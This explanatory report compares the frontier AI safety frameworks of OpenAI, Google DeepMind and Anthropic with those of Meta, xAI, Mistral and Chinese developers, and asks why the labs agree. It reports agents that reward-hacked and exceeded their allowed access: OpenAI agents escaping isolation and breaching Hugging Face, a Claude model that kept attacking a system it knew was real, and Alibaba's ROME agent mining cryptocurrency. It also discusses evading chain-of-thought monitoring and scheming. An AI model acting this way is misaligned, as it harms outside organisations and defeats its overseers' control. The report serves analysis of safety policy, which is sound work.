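# Safety priorities at Meta, xAI, Mistral and Chinese AI developers, compared with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic

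## What the three labs agree on, and who the other developers are

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic ("the three labs") develop GPT, Gemini and Claude, three of the most capable families of artificial intelligence (AI) models. All three have published very similar accounts of how such models might cause severe harm and what the labs do to prevent it. Each lab tests whether its models could help someone make a biological weapon. Each also prepares for AI systems that automate AI research, and for loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, modify or shut down an AI system.

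Staff also moved between the labs, and some of their early research was joint work, so they may agree because people carried ideas from one lab to another. They may also have reached the same view independently because they faced the same facts. Or every company may have followed a template set by laws, codes and voluntary pledges. Comparing the labs with other developers offers a way to tell these explanations apart. These developers include Meta, xAI and Mistral in the West, and Zhipu, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and ByteDance in China.

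### How a safety framework works

The labs state their priorities most fully in their safety frameworks, the documents in which they publish which severe risks they test for, what results trigger action, and what action follows. Anthropic adopted the first one in September 2023, based on an idea from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had a framework by December 2025, including Meta and xAI but not Mistral or the Chinese developers.

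In a framework, the developer first identifies how a model could contribute to great harm, usually through chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, or AI systems that speed up AI development beyond anyone's ability to manage it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) defines "severe" as more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

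The developer then sets a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which it must add safeguards or stop. Most thresholds describe what a person could do with the model rather than a test score. METR quotes the biology and chemistry thresholds from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). A model reaches "High" if it gives meaningful help to novices with basic technical training who want to create a known threat. It reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process of making a biological threat without a human.

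All three labs measure "help" against a fixed baseline in the past. OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses a world without generative AI, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) suggests, for its threshold on novel weapons, a world with only the best AI models of 2023. If each new model were compared with its predecessor instead, it would add only a little help, and a lab might never reach its own threshold.

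Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could help cause severe harm. OpenAI runs a set of standard tests and weighs the results alongside expert red-teaming (deliberate attempts to draw out harmful behaviour) and evaluations by outside parties. A model that does poorly on these tests may do better once users find better prompts and tools, so OpenAI treats the ability it measures as a lower bound. It has also treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its critical levels so that it gets a warning before a model can reach a critical level between two assessments.

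If a model crosses a threshold, the developer adds two sorts of safeguard. Deployment safeguards apply to the model in use and include training it to refuse harmful requests, filtering questions and answers, and checking accounts. Security measures protect the weights, the trained parameters that make up the model, because a thief could remove the refusals the lab trained in. A developer that releases open weights, publishing the parameters so that anyone can run and alter them, gives up that protection. Google still allows for an open release if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks.

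Some risk remains after the safeguards, and someone has to decide whether to accept it. For a model at a critical level, Google DeepMind requires a safety case, a reasoned argument with evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. A developer can also use staged release, giving a few users access first and granting wider access, or publishing the weights, after further testing.

OpenAI's model Astra went through most of these steps in 2026. On 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Two weeks later, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that, with the right tools, the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Astra was the first OpenAI model to be rated Critical,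 a rating that requires the company to have safeguards in place during development and not only before release, as the High rating does. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needed one safety review before it could move from research to use by employees and another before it could be released to customers. The company had also held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

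### The three frameworks side by side

Anthropic's policy is at version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026. Google DeepMind's framework is at version 3.1, which Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, still found to be the newest edition in late September. OpenAI has two documents. The Preparedness Framework is its own approach to the most serious risks, and the Frontier Governance Framework, as OpenAI (2026) explained on publishing it, applies parts of that approach to legal duties in California and the European Union. The Preparedness Framework is the older by a year, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a new version was in preparation. (The breach, in July 2026, was the work of OpenAI's own AI agents, which broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during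 an evaluation.)

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current edition | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) | Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025); Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 (April 2026) |
| Weapons | Chemical and biological | Biological and chemical in the Preparedness Framework; all CBRN in the Governance Framework | All CBRN |
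| Cyberattacks | No threshold | In both documents | One critical level |
| AI that does AI research | One threshold | "AI self-improvement" in the Preparedness Framework; part of loss of control in the Governance Framework | Two critical levels |
| Misaligned AI, loss of control | One threshold, for AI in high-stakes settings | Three tiers in the Governance Framework, mostly exploratory | One tracked level, for stealth and situational awareness |
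| Manipulation of people | No threshold | A category without tiers in the Governance Framework | One critical level, exploratory |
| Form of the thresholds | Four, each with a company plan and a recommendation to the industry | High and Critical; three tiers in the Governance Framework | Five critical levels and two lower, tracked ones |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal safety reviews, with a Safety Advisory Group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board above them | An "appropriate governance function", without a name |

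The policies are most alike on AI that does AI research. Anthropic would consider its threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs, or if AI progress doubled in pace and automation plausibly explained much of the change. Google has a separate level for each case: a model that can fully automate the work of any of its AI research teams at comparable cost, and a model whose use has substantially accelerated AI progress. For full automation, both companies recommend security at level 4 on a scale from RAND, an American research institute. Both present this as a standard for the whole field, not as a promise to meet it alone.

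All three labs' frameworks include that reservation about acting alone. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind. The current policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the industry should do. Anthropic reasons that if a careful developer stops, the least careful will set the pace. When Google DeepMind judges the remaining risk of a release, it may take into account that a rival's public model has the same dangerous ability and weaker safeguards. The Decoder reported that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable protection, provided that overall risk does not rise. A release by Meta or DeepSeek can therefore change what the three labs allow themselves to do.

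The labs also differ. Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks, although METR lists cyber operations among the risks covered by Anthropic's May 2025 policy. OpenAI does have a cyber threshold, which Astra crossed. On manipulation, OpenAI and Google DeepMind moved in opposite directions within half a year. In April 2025, Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI no longer regarded mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. That September, Google DeepMind added a critical level for manipulation. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) tied the addition to the company's own research on how generative AI manipulates people. OpenAI has since included manipulation again, but in its document for regulators, with the comment that monitoring after release may deal with it better than testing beforehand.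 A legal requirement is a more likely reason for this agreement on manipulation than a change of mind.

Google DeepMind's tracked levels, the newest element, sit below its critical levels and mark significant rather than severe harm. One covers CBRN weapons. The other applies when a model can understand its situation and evade basic oversight well enough that the company cannot rule out its "significantly undermining human control". *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on the model of that name, assesses the critical and tracked levels separately. It reports no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, though some parts of the work are becoming automated.

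Anthropic is the most specific about who is responsible for a decision. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve a Risk Report every three to six months and make the final decision on releases. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on what competitors are doing, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in the company's governance, must also approve. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report (Anthropic, 2026).

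### The research behind the frameworks

The labs also work on the same technical problems, and five lines of research recur at all of them.

- Training from human feedback: people compare a model's answers, and training shifts the model towards the answers they prefer.
- Oversight of models stronger than their overseers, or "scalable oversight": researchers look for ways in which people, often with the help of other AI systems, can judge work that they could not check unaided.
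- Interpretability: researchers study the computations inside a model to find out how it arrives at what it does.
- Monitoring of written reasoning: a person or a second AI system reads the intermediate steps that a model writes down before it answers or acts, its "chain of thought", and looks for signs of cheating or deception.
- Dangerous-capability evaluations: beyond running the tests, researchers have to work out what a fair measure of, say, help with a weapon would be.

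Several of these appear in the frameworks. Anthropic plans to use interpretability when it assesses its models' behaviour. Google names chain-of-thought monitoring as a safeguard for risky internal uses, and one of OpenAI's criteria for the second of its three loss-of-control tiers is that a model can evade such monitoring. The method depends on models continuing to write down their intentions. OpenAI points out that a model is easier to catch cheating if it states in its reasoning that it means to cheat. Constantin put the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of computing power.

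### The other developers

The outside developers differ from the three labs, and from one another, in country, in business and in what they do with their weights.

- Meta, the American owner of Facebook and Instagram, made its name in AI with the Llama models, whose weights it published.
- xAI is the American company that Elon Musk founded in 2023. It makes the Grok models, and has published the weights of some older versions while keeping newer ones closed.
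- Mistral, a French company from 2023, gives its own name to most of its models. It publishes the weights of many and sells access to others.
- Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai abroad, grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Its main models are the GLM series, largely with open weights.
- DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, grew out of a Chinese hedge fund. It publishes the weights of its main models, among them V3 and R1.
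- Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company, develops Qwen, a large family with mostly open weights and some closed models at the top.
- Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, makes the Kimi models and has released the weights of its K2 series.
- ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, runs the Doubao assistant on its Seed models. It keeps most of the leading ones closed.

### What the comparison can test

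The three frameworks are similar, but they are not three independent judgements. Google lists OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents among those that informed its own, and OpenAI credits METR's proposal. The labs also have former colleagues in common, see much the same abilities emerge in their models, and answer to many of the same laws. Any of these influences could have produced much the same documents, so readers cannot tell from the documents alone why the labs agree.

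Looking at other developers helps separate the possible explanations for the three labs' agreement. If it spread through people, it should be strong at companies whose founders or safety staff came from the three labs and weak elsewhere. If the risks themselves produce it, a developer with no such ties should arrive at similar tests once its models become capable enough to worry about, whether or not anyone requires it to publish them. If it comes from a template, companies under the same law or pledge should list the same risks soon after the rule appears, perhaps with little research behind the list. METR's comparison already shows some variety to explain, since Meta's framework covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons but not loss of control, which xAI's does include.

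None of these companies is a clean test case, because all of them can read what the labs publish. A developer can copy a threshold from a public document without having absorbed a colleague's convictions or discovered the risk for itself, so resemblance alone is weak evidence of either. A missing framework is also weak evidence of indifference, because a company may run tests that it never describes. Stronger evidence would be a test that a developer devised before any rule required it, or a release that it delayed, to its own disadvantage, because of the test's results.

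## The view that the agreement was inherited

The simplest explanation of the agreement is that the three labs inherited it. Much of their safety staff came from one small community, whose members had settled on their main worries years before any lab sold a chatbot. They learned the subject from the same few books, papers and online forums. When they changed employers, they took with them their views on which problems were worth working on, which methods to use and what counted as evidence.

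### How ideas moved with people

The problem list is the easiest part to trace. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) begins the field's history with the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warned that a machine far more intelligent than people could cause human extinction. In 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four co-authors turned that worry into a research agenda, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Their five problems were harmful side effects, reward hacking (a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted), scalable oversight, safe exploration of new actions, and robustness when conditions differ from those in training. Amodei and Olah were then at Google Brain, which has since merged with DeepMind, and co-author John Schulman was at OpenAI. Amodei and Olah later moved to OpenAI and helped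 found Anthropic in 2021.

Methods spread the same way. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind jointly published a method for training a system from human preferences, the forerunner of the training from human feedback that all three labs use. Paul Christiano of OpenAI was the lead author. His co-author Jan Leike, then at DeepMind, later led OpenAI's research on making AI systems do what people intend, and then joined Anthropic.

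Prestige and money can spread a method too. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, calls the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability (reverse-engineering a model) "misguided" and attributes it to "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". But Transformer also reported that Google DeepMind had reduced some of this work, so a lab can move away from a method that the community favours.

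A community also teaches its members what to accept as proof. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute examined the evidence that AI models "scheme", or covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend. They found that "a small set of overlapping authors" had written most of the papers, and that none of the main ones appeared to have gone through formal peer review. Much of the evidence consisted of striking episodes without a control condition. In the most famous one, GPT-4 posed as a blind person to get a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA. People who cite the episode often leave out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and done the web browsing for the model.

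Summerfield and colleagues compare research on AI scheming to 1970s research on ape language, in which hopeful trainers unknowingly prompted the signs they wanted to see. Their criticism does not automatically apply to tests of whether a model helps people with weapons, because a lab can compare people who have the model with people who do not.

### From an evaluation group to three labs

Capability thresholds are the best-documented case of inheritance, because the people involved have said who gave what to whom. In 2023, ARC Evals was a team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano had founded after leaving OpenAI. The team became a separate non-profit called METR that December. It studied whether AI agents could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to new obstacles, an ability it named "autonomous replication and adaptation".

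It proposed that companies promise to add safeguards or stop once a model reached a threshold. Holden Karnofsky later explained such conditional promises in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) asked each company to set out thresholds, safeguards and tests, as the labs' frameworks now do. It also asked each company to state whether it would pause if its protections fell behind, and how outsiders could check that it kept its word.

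The two worked examples were autonomous replication and help with bioweapons. METR credited Christiano with much of the content and design, and Karnofsky with help on the framing. Karnofsky had co-founded Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, and sat on OpenAI's board. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he recalls working with METR to "develop and pitch" the idea.

Anthropic adopted it first, on 19 September 2023, a week before METR published its own description. Anthropic wrote that it had designed the policy "in the spirit of" the framework that Christiano and ARC Evals were developing. The policy sorted models into AI safety levels, loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous organisms. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks testing for early signs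 of self-replication. Anthropic developed those tasks in consultation with Christiano and ARC Evals.

The ties included formal roles as well as advice. A reader's comment under *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists the first five members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, including Christiano and Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, whose security scale Anthropic and Google now both use. Karnofsky, who had helped devise the idea and persuade companies of it, joined Anthropic, the first company to adopt it, in January 2025. He led the work on the 2026 version of the policy, which dropped the promise to pause.

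OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's policy, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. OpenAI's framework differed from Anthropic's policy by grading risks from low to critical and by including persuasion, which Anthropic did not treat as a catastrophic risk. But it also had a category for "model autonomy", which, as METR noted in its March 2025 comparison, included autonomous replication and automated AI research. Both companies also used the same figure to describe a catastrophe, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Inheritance is harder to trace at Google DeepMind, because the influence it acknowledged came from the other two labs' published documents, which any company could have read.

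The labs may also have taken some of the same ideas from governments. Anthropic cited policy proposals from the UK, the EU and the US among the models for its first policy. Its *Responsible Capability Scaling* welcomed the British government's support for such policies. Several developers had already agreed with the White House in July 2023 to test their models for self-replication.

A defender of the inheritance view can answer that the community meant its ideas to reach governments. METR hoped that voluntary policies would give regulators tested practices to start from and experienced people to hire. Karnofsky says one of the original goals was to make safeguards easier for governments to require by having many companies adopt them first. On this view, a law that resembles the labs' frameworks may have come from the same ideas, so its existence does not show that the labs reached their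 views separately.

### What scholars and critics make of the community

Social scientists call a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge an "epistemic community". *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) applies the term to people who came to AI safety through effective altruism (a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good), longtermism (the view that the far future should greatly influence what people do now) and the study of threats to human survival. It describes how the community spreads and sustains its ideas through web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions.

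Ahmed and colleagues sketch a typical path. A computer science student joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows online debates about the future of AI and decides to work on its risks. The student then takes a job building language models at a technology company and spends evenings reading safety papers on the same forums. No manager has to tell such an employee which dangers to take seriously. Ahmed and colleagues argue that the spread of members through companies, universities and policy organisations guarantees the community a continuing say in how the world discusses AI. Their study describes this path well, but they did not set out to measure how much of the labs' agreement came from it.

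The channel has been well funded. According to Transformer, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to advanced AI. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder. The same group of donors supports many of the programmes that train newcomers.

Roytburg and Miller tried to measure how closed the community is. They collected 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and mapped who had written with whom. Of the collaborations that involved a safety researcher, 73.5% were with another safety researcher, and 5% of papers supplied more than 85% of the links between the two fields. These figures overstate the separation somewhat, because the study classified authors by the keywords in their papers, and co-authors get the same keywords from a shared paper.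 The study also left out preprints that had not appeared at a conference, and much safety research never appears at one. Its main limitation is that it compares safety with ethics, so it cannot show whether a safety researcher at OpenAI thinks like one at Anthropic because of their shared circle or because of the systems they both work on.

David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until recently most academics considered the field "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies interpretability at Harvard, compared their suspicion to what people feel towards "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion".

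Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, was the best-known critic at a developer other than OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. He has argued for years that intelligence does not by itself produce a wish to dominate, which people got from evolution, and that language models don't understand the physical world or plan well enough to take over. He too has likened the fear of AI catastrophe to a religion. If he is right, loss of control is prominent in the labs' frameworks because of who wrote them.

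However, LeCun's own career counts against a simple version of the inheritance view. He shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. All three helped build the modern study of neural networks, and they worked closely together when few others believed in it. Hinton and Bengio now warn of the danger that LeCun dismisses, so their shared scientific background did not lead all three to the same view.

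### What the view predicts

If the labs inherited their priorities, an outside developer should start without them. Loss of control and the automation of AI research test this better than biological weapons and cyberattacks, which governments worried about long before language models existed. For years, few people outside this community worked on either of the first two. If the view is right, a developer should take up these two concerns after hiring from the three labs, and lose interest if those people leave. A company that prepared for loss of control before any such hire, and before any law or pledge required it, would be evidence against the view.

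If the policies were copied, they should also share details that have no strong reason behind them. Two teams that study the same danger may both decide to test for it, but they are unlikely to independently choose the same odd phrase or cut-off. The figure of hundreds of billions of dollars is one such detail. METR shows another in the policy of Magic, an American start-up that makes coding models, which lists "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation", METR's own term, among its threats. The RAND scale is weaker evidence of copying, because a company looking for a published standard of model security has few to choose from.

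METR's comparison of March 2025 covered nine policies from companies other than the three labs and found capability thresholds in six of them. Meta had thresholds but did not cover loss of control. Naver, a South Korean internet company, named loss of control but had no thresholds by METR's count. Companies can evidently adopt the method without sharing the worry that inspired it. METR had designed it to appeal both to people who fear a catastrophe and to people who think it is too early to worry, so a company's thresholds are weak evidence of what it believes.

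### Whether ancestry counts against a belief

Even a complete record of who trained whom would not show that the labs are wrong. Doctors agree about infection partly because they went to similar medical schools, which is little reason to distrust them. Experts often share a training because it is good. The labs' defenders can argue that the people who have thought longest about dangerous AI will train most of those who are good at testing for it, and that any company that needs such tests will hire them.

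The labs' shared origins do make their agreement weaker evidence. Suppose each lab has a 70% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and both answers are equally likely at the outset. If the three labs judge independently and all agree, the chance that they are right is 0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³), or about 93%. If two of them copy the third, the chance stays at 70%. The three labs probably fall between these two cases, since they share many ideas but run tests on their own models.

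To discredit the belief itself, a critic would have to show that the community would hold it even if it were false. The insularity that Summerfield and Transformer describe makes this a fair suspicion, but members of the community do disagree. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked 17 AI safety experts the same broad questions and found the field more divided than an outsider might expect. The interviewer had asked them not to defer to other people's opinions, which may have brought out differences that usually stay hidden.

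They also revise their ideas. By December 2025, METR no longer listed autonomous replication among the threats covered by Anthropic's or OpenAI's policy, although it had been one of the two original examples. Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to expect a single clear line between safe and dangerous models. Anthropic tightened its safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after work that included a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky changed his mind in response to what Anthropic had learned, but the change also suited the company, which would otherwise have had to keep an expensive promise.

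The fear of losing control is also older than the community. *Contesting AI Safety*, from Tech Policy Press, traces it to a 1960 essay by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned that increasingly capable machines might come to dominate people. Wiener cannot have got the idea from the community's forums or funders, because they did not exist yet. But he also had no capable AI system to observe, so his essay is little help in deciding whether developers who do have one would develop the same fear independently.

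## The view that the risks themselves produce the agreement

Today's developers have the capable systems that Wiener lacked. If similar models have similar dangers, every competent developer that studies its own models should find similar risks, regardless of who trained its staff. Aircraft makers, for example, all design against stalling because any wing loses lift when it meets the air at too steep an angle, and none of them needed to learn about this danger from a rival's engineers.

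Leading AI models are alike enough to make the comparison plausible. Nearly all are large transformers, a type of neural network, and first learn to predict text and code from much the same public sources. Developers then improve them with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a person or program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent.

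### How similar training leads to similar dangers

Programming and hacking draw on the same skills. To fix a bug, a model has to read unfamiliar code, work out where it fails and test that guess. Attacking a system involves much the same steps, followed by exploiting the failure. A company that sells a coding assistant can train it to refuse to attack systems, but cannot easily build it without the ability to do so.

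In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published tests of about 20 Chinese and Western models. Clark (2025) reported in *Import AI 422* that the researchers found higher cyber risks in more capable models, and no measurable threat from models below a minimum level of general ability. The models exploited simple flaws well but struggled with those that took more reasoning, and none could complete an attack from start to finish. A year later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without a person directing them.

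Reward hacking comes from the training method. The score is only a proxy for what the developer wants, since a program can more easily check whether code passes its tests than whether the code is good. Suppose an honest attempt at a task succeeds with probability *p*, and a shortcut fools the scorer with probability *q*. If the model tries both, training favours the shortcut whenever *q* is greater than *p*. On a task the model cannot solve, *p* is zero, so a shortcut that works even occasionally gets a higher average score than an honest attempt. This argument applies regardless of who the developer is or what its staff have read.

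OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent from about a decade ago that played a boat-racing game and kept collecting the same targets instead of finishing the race. A recent model, asked to recreate a piece of software, got hold of the original and submitted a copy. DeepSeek chose how to score its R1 model's answers partly to avoid the same problem.

Agents can also exceed their authorised scope. Access, passwords and computing power help with almost any task, so an agent that tries many routes to its goal may acquire them even when its instructions don't allow it. Developers also find it easier to score whether an agent finished a task than whether it respected every limit along the way.

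The best evidence of this from outside the three labs comes from Alibaba. *Let It Flow*, the company's paper on training an agent called ROME, reports that the agent opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer and diverted processors to mine cryptocurrency. It concludes that such behaviour could arise spontaneously during reinforcement learning. Alibaba's researchers published the paper in December 2025, more than half a year before the American companies disclosed their own incidents.

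### The incidents of 2026

OpenAI's incident was the most serious. In July 2026 the company was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws, and had reduced their safeguards to measure their full ability. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and offline, but they found ways to exchange messages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, looking for answers to the test.

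OpenAI counts reward hacking among the main causes. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. Most agents had already cheated their way to the right answer but wrongly believed the grader would also check how they got it. They kept attacking for days without improving their scores. OpenAI also found that a training run behind the main model had reinforced complex cheating, which became more common during the run. That fits the mechanism closely, although OpenAI says only that it "may have contributed".

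OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July. Two days later, Anthropic began searching 141,006 of its own test runs for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations, the earliest in April. Irregular, an outside company, had supplied the test environments. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, so Claude mistook real systems for part of the exercise. One model, Opus 4.7, carried on after recognising that its target was real, Mythos 5 suspected this but then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, and a newer research model stopped.

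In August, Meta announced that one of its models had also broken into another company's systems during a test by Irregular. *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (Reuters, 2026) quotes Irregular as saying the cause was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed. Google made a similar disclosure in September. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May, again in an Irregular test with the same security problems, and stopped once it recognised that the companies were real.

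Models from four companies broke into real systems, but the Anthropic, Meta and Google cases are not independent of each other. One contractor's error gave all three companies' models the opening, and the tests had told those models to attack something. These incidents show that models from separate teams had become able to break into poorly protected systems. They are much weaker evidence that the models tend to ignore limits, because the models had false information about what the limits were. OpenAI's agents forced their own way out, so their case is better evidence of that tendency. The ROME case is useful because it involved another company in another country and did not share a test with the others.

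METR had found signs of a wider problem before any of these disclosures. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, concluded that the agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", which run without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them hard to shut down. The Decoder reported that the study documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. But METR avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, so the total does not show whether the same failures occurred at each.

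Claude and Gemini had broken into real systems by May, but the labs' attention came later, through contact with others. Anthropic found its cases only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look, and Irregular says it notified the labs in late July. OpenAI was also slow to recognize the problem in its own systems. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents posting messages and using the internet without permission, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had failed to act on several such signs. A danger can therefore be present in a developer's models for months without the developer making it a priority.

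The companies also disagreed about what had gone wrong. OpenAI called its agents' behaviour misaligned. Anthropic considered its own cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and Google, according to Eastern Eye's *How did Google's Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*, did not regard Gemini's behaviour as misalignment. The difference between an open connection and a forced one justifies some of this disagreement. But Opus 4.7 kept attacking a system it had identified as real, which is hard to blame entirely on the test.

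### Multiple discovery

Science has many examples of people reaching the same result separately. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both developed calculus, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace each arrived at natural selection. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961) that such "multiples" are the normal pattern. He and his colleague Elinor Barber had studied 264 of them, 179 with two discoverers and the rest with three or more. He suspected that many apparently single discoveries would have been multiples if other researchers had not stopped work when they learned that someone else had finished first. In his account, once a field has the necessary knowledge and tools, a discovery no longer depends on one particular person.

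In Merton's account, people could make a discovery independently even if they had read the same sources. Darwin and Wallace both drew on Thomas Malthus's essay on population, but each also had years of his own observations of plants and animals, and Wallace reached his conclusion without having seen Darwin's unpublished theory. By the same standard, two AI developers may read the same paper on reward hacking and still discover separately that their own models do it.

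In a 1959 essay on the conservation of energy, the historian Thomas Kuhn argued that the dozen or so scientists credited with discovering it independently had not all said the same thing. Their claims looked alike mainly to later readers who already knew the finished theory. Readers can make the same mistake when comparing companies' risk lists, since two companies can both write "loss of control" and mean different things.

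### Who holds the view

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave the best-known version of this view when he wrote about the Shanghai tests under the headline "China cares about the same safety risks as us". He saw "almost a 1:1 overlap" between the risks in the Shanghai paper and those that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google cover in the reports they publish with new models. The risks do overlap, as the paper covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, persuasion, self-replication and deception during AI research.

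The host of The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, a podcast interview with Brian Tse of the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, thinks that Chinese researchers are "quite naturally" grappling with the same concerns. Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, lists autonomous weapons, disinformation, and AI-enabled cyber operations and biological research among the risks that cross borders. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) says that leading scientists in both Silicon Valley and Shanghai do not know how to keep AI safe as it grows more powerful.

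The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), is the broadest international statement on the risks. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and over 30 countries and international organisations, including China but not the United States, nominated its advisory panel. It divides the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic effects, and covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control. It also notes that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests.

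This is good evidence that experts from many countries can discuss one list of risks, but weaker evidence that each country would have written the same list on its own. The panel gave only technical feedback, and the report does not represent the governments' views. This edition narrowed the subject to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, leaving out bias, privacy and copyright, which the previous edition covered. The companies that reviewed it included OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, but not xAI, Mistral or any Chinese developer.

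### The same papers and the same tests

The main objection is that developers everywhere read the same research and run the same tests. In the Shanghai study, for example, the laboratory used Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK's AI Security Institute, as AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* points out. To test for deception, it adopted an experimental design from Anthropic and Redwood Research, an American safety group. One of its sets of questions on dangerous knowledge, WMDP, came partly from the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco. AI Frontiers calls the general process an "organic diffusion of best practices", and adds that Chinese work had previously engaged little with CBRN risks or with deception by models that do AI research.

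The audience may also have shaped the list. Colville observes in *_China_Chatbot_26* that the laboratory published in English, on the opening day of a Shanghai conference aimed partly at foreigners, and left out the political content that Chinese regulators also treat as a safety issue. Clark had noticed the same omission.

Much of the Chinese evidence also comes through one organisation, Concordia AI. It worked with the laboratory on the study, one of its staff helped write the international report, and it runs a website that rates models' capability and safety. Its work may be excellent, but these three contributions should not be counted as independent Chinese views.

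The objection explains why the questions are alike but not the answers, because a borrowed test can come out either way. The Shanghai researchers found that most models did not show the deceptive behaviour they were looking for, and that Alibaba's Qwen models, rather than the most capable models, posed the greatest risk of uncontrolled self-replication. No Western paper could have supplied these findings about the models. They still depend on the quality of the tests, and a flawed test misleads everyone who borrows it. Clark himself dismissed two of the Shanghai experiments, and thought one of them mainly measured how well models follow instructions.

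The objection has less force against accidents. Alibaba's researchers could have taken their vocabulary from Western papers, but not the cryptocurrency mining.

### What the view predicts

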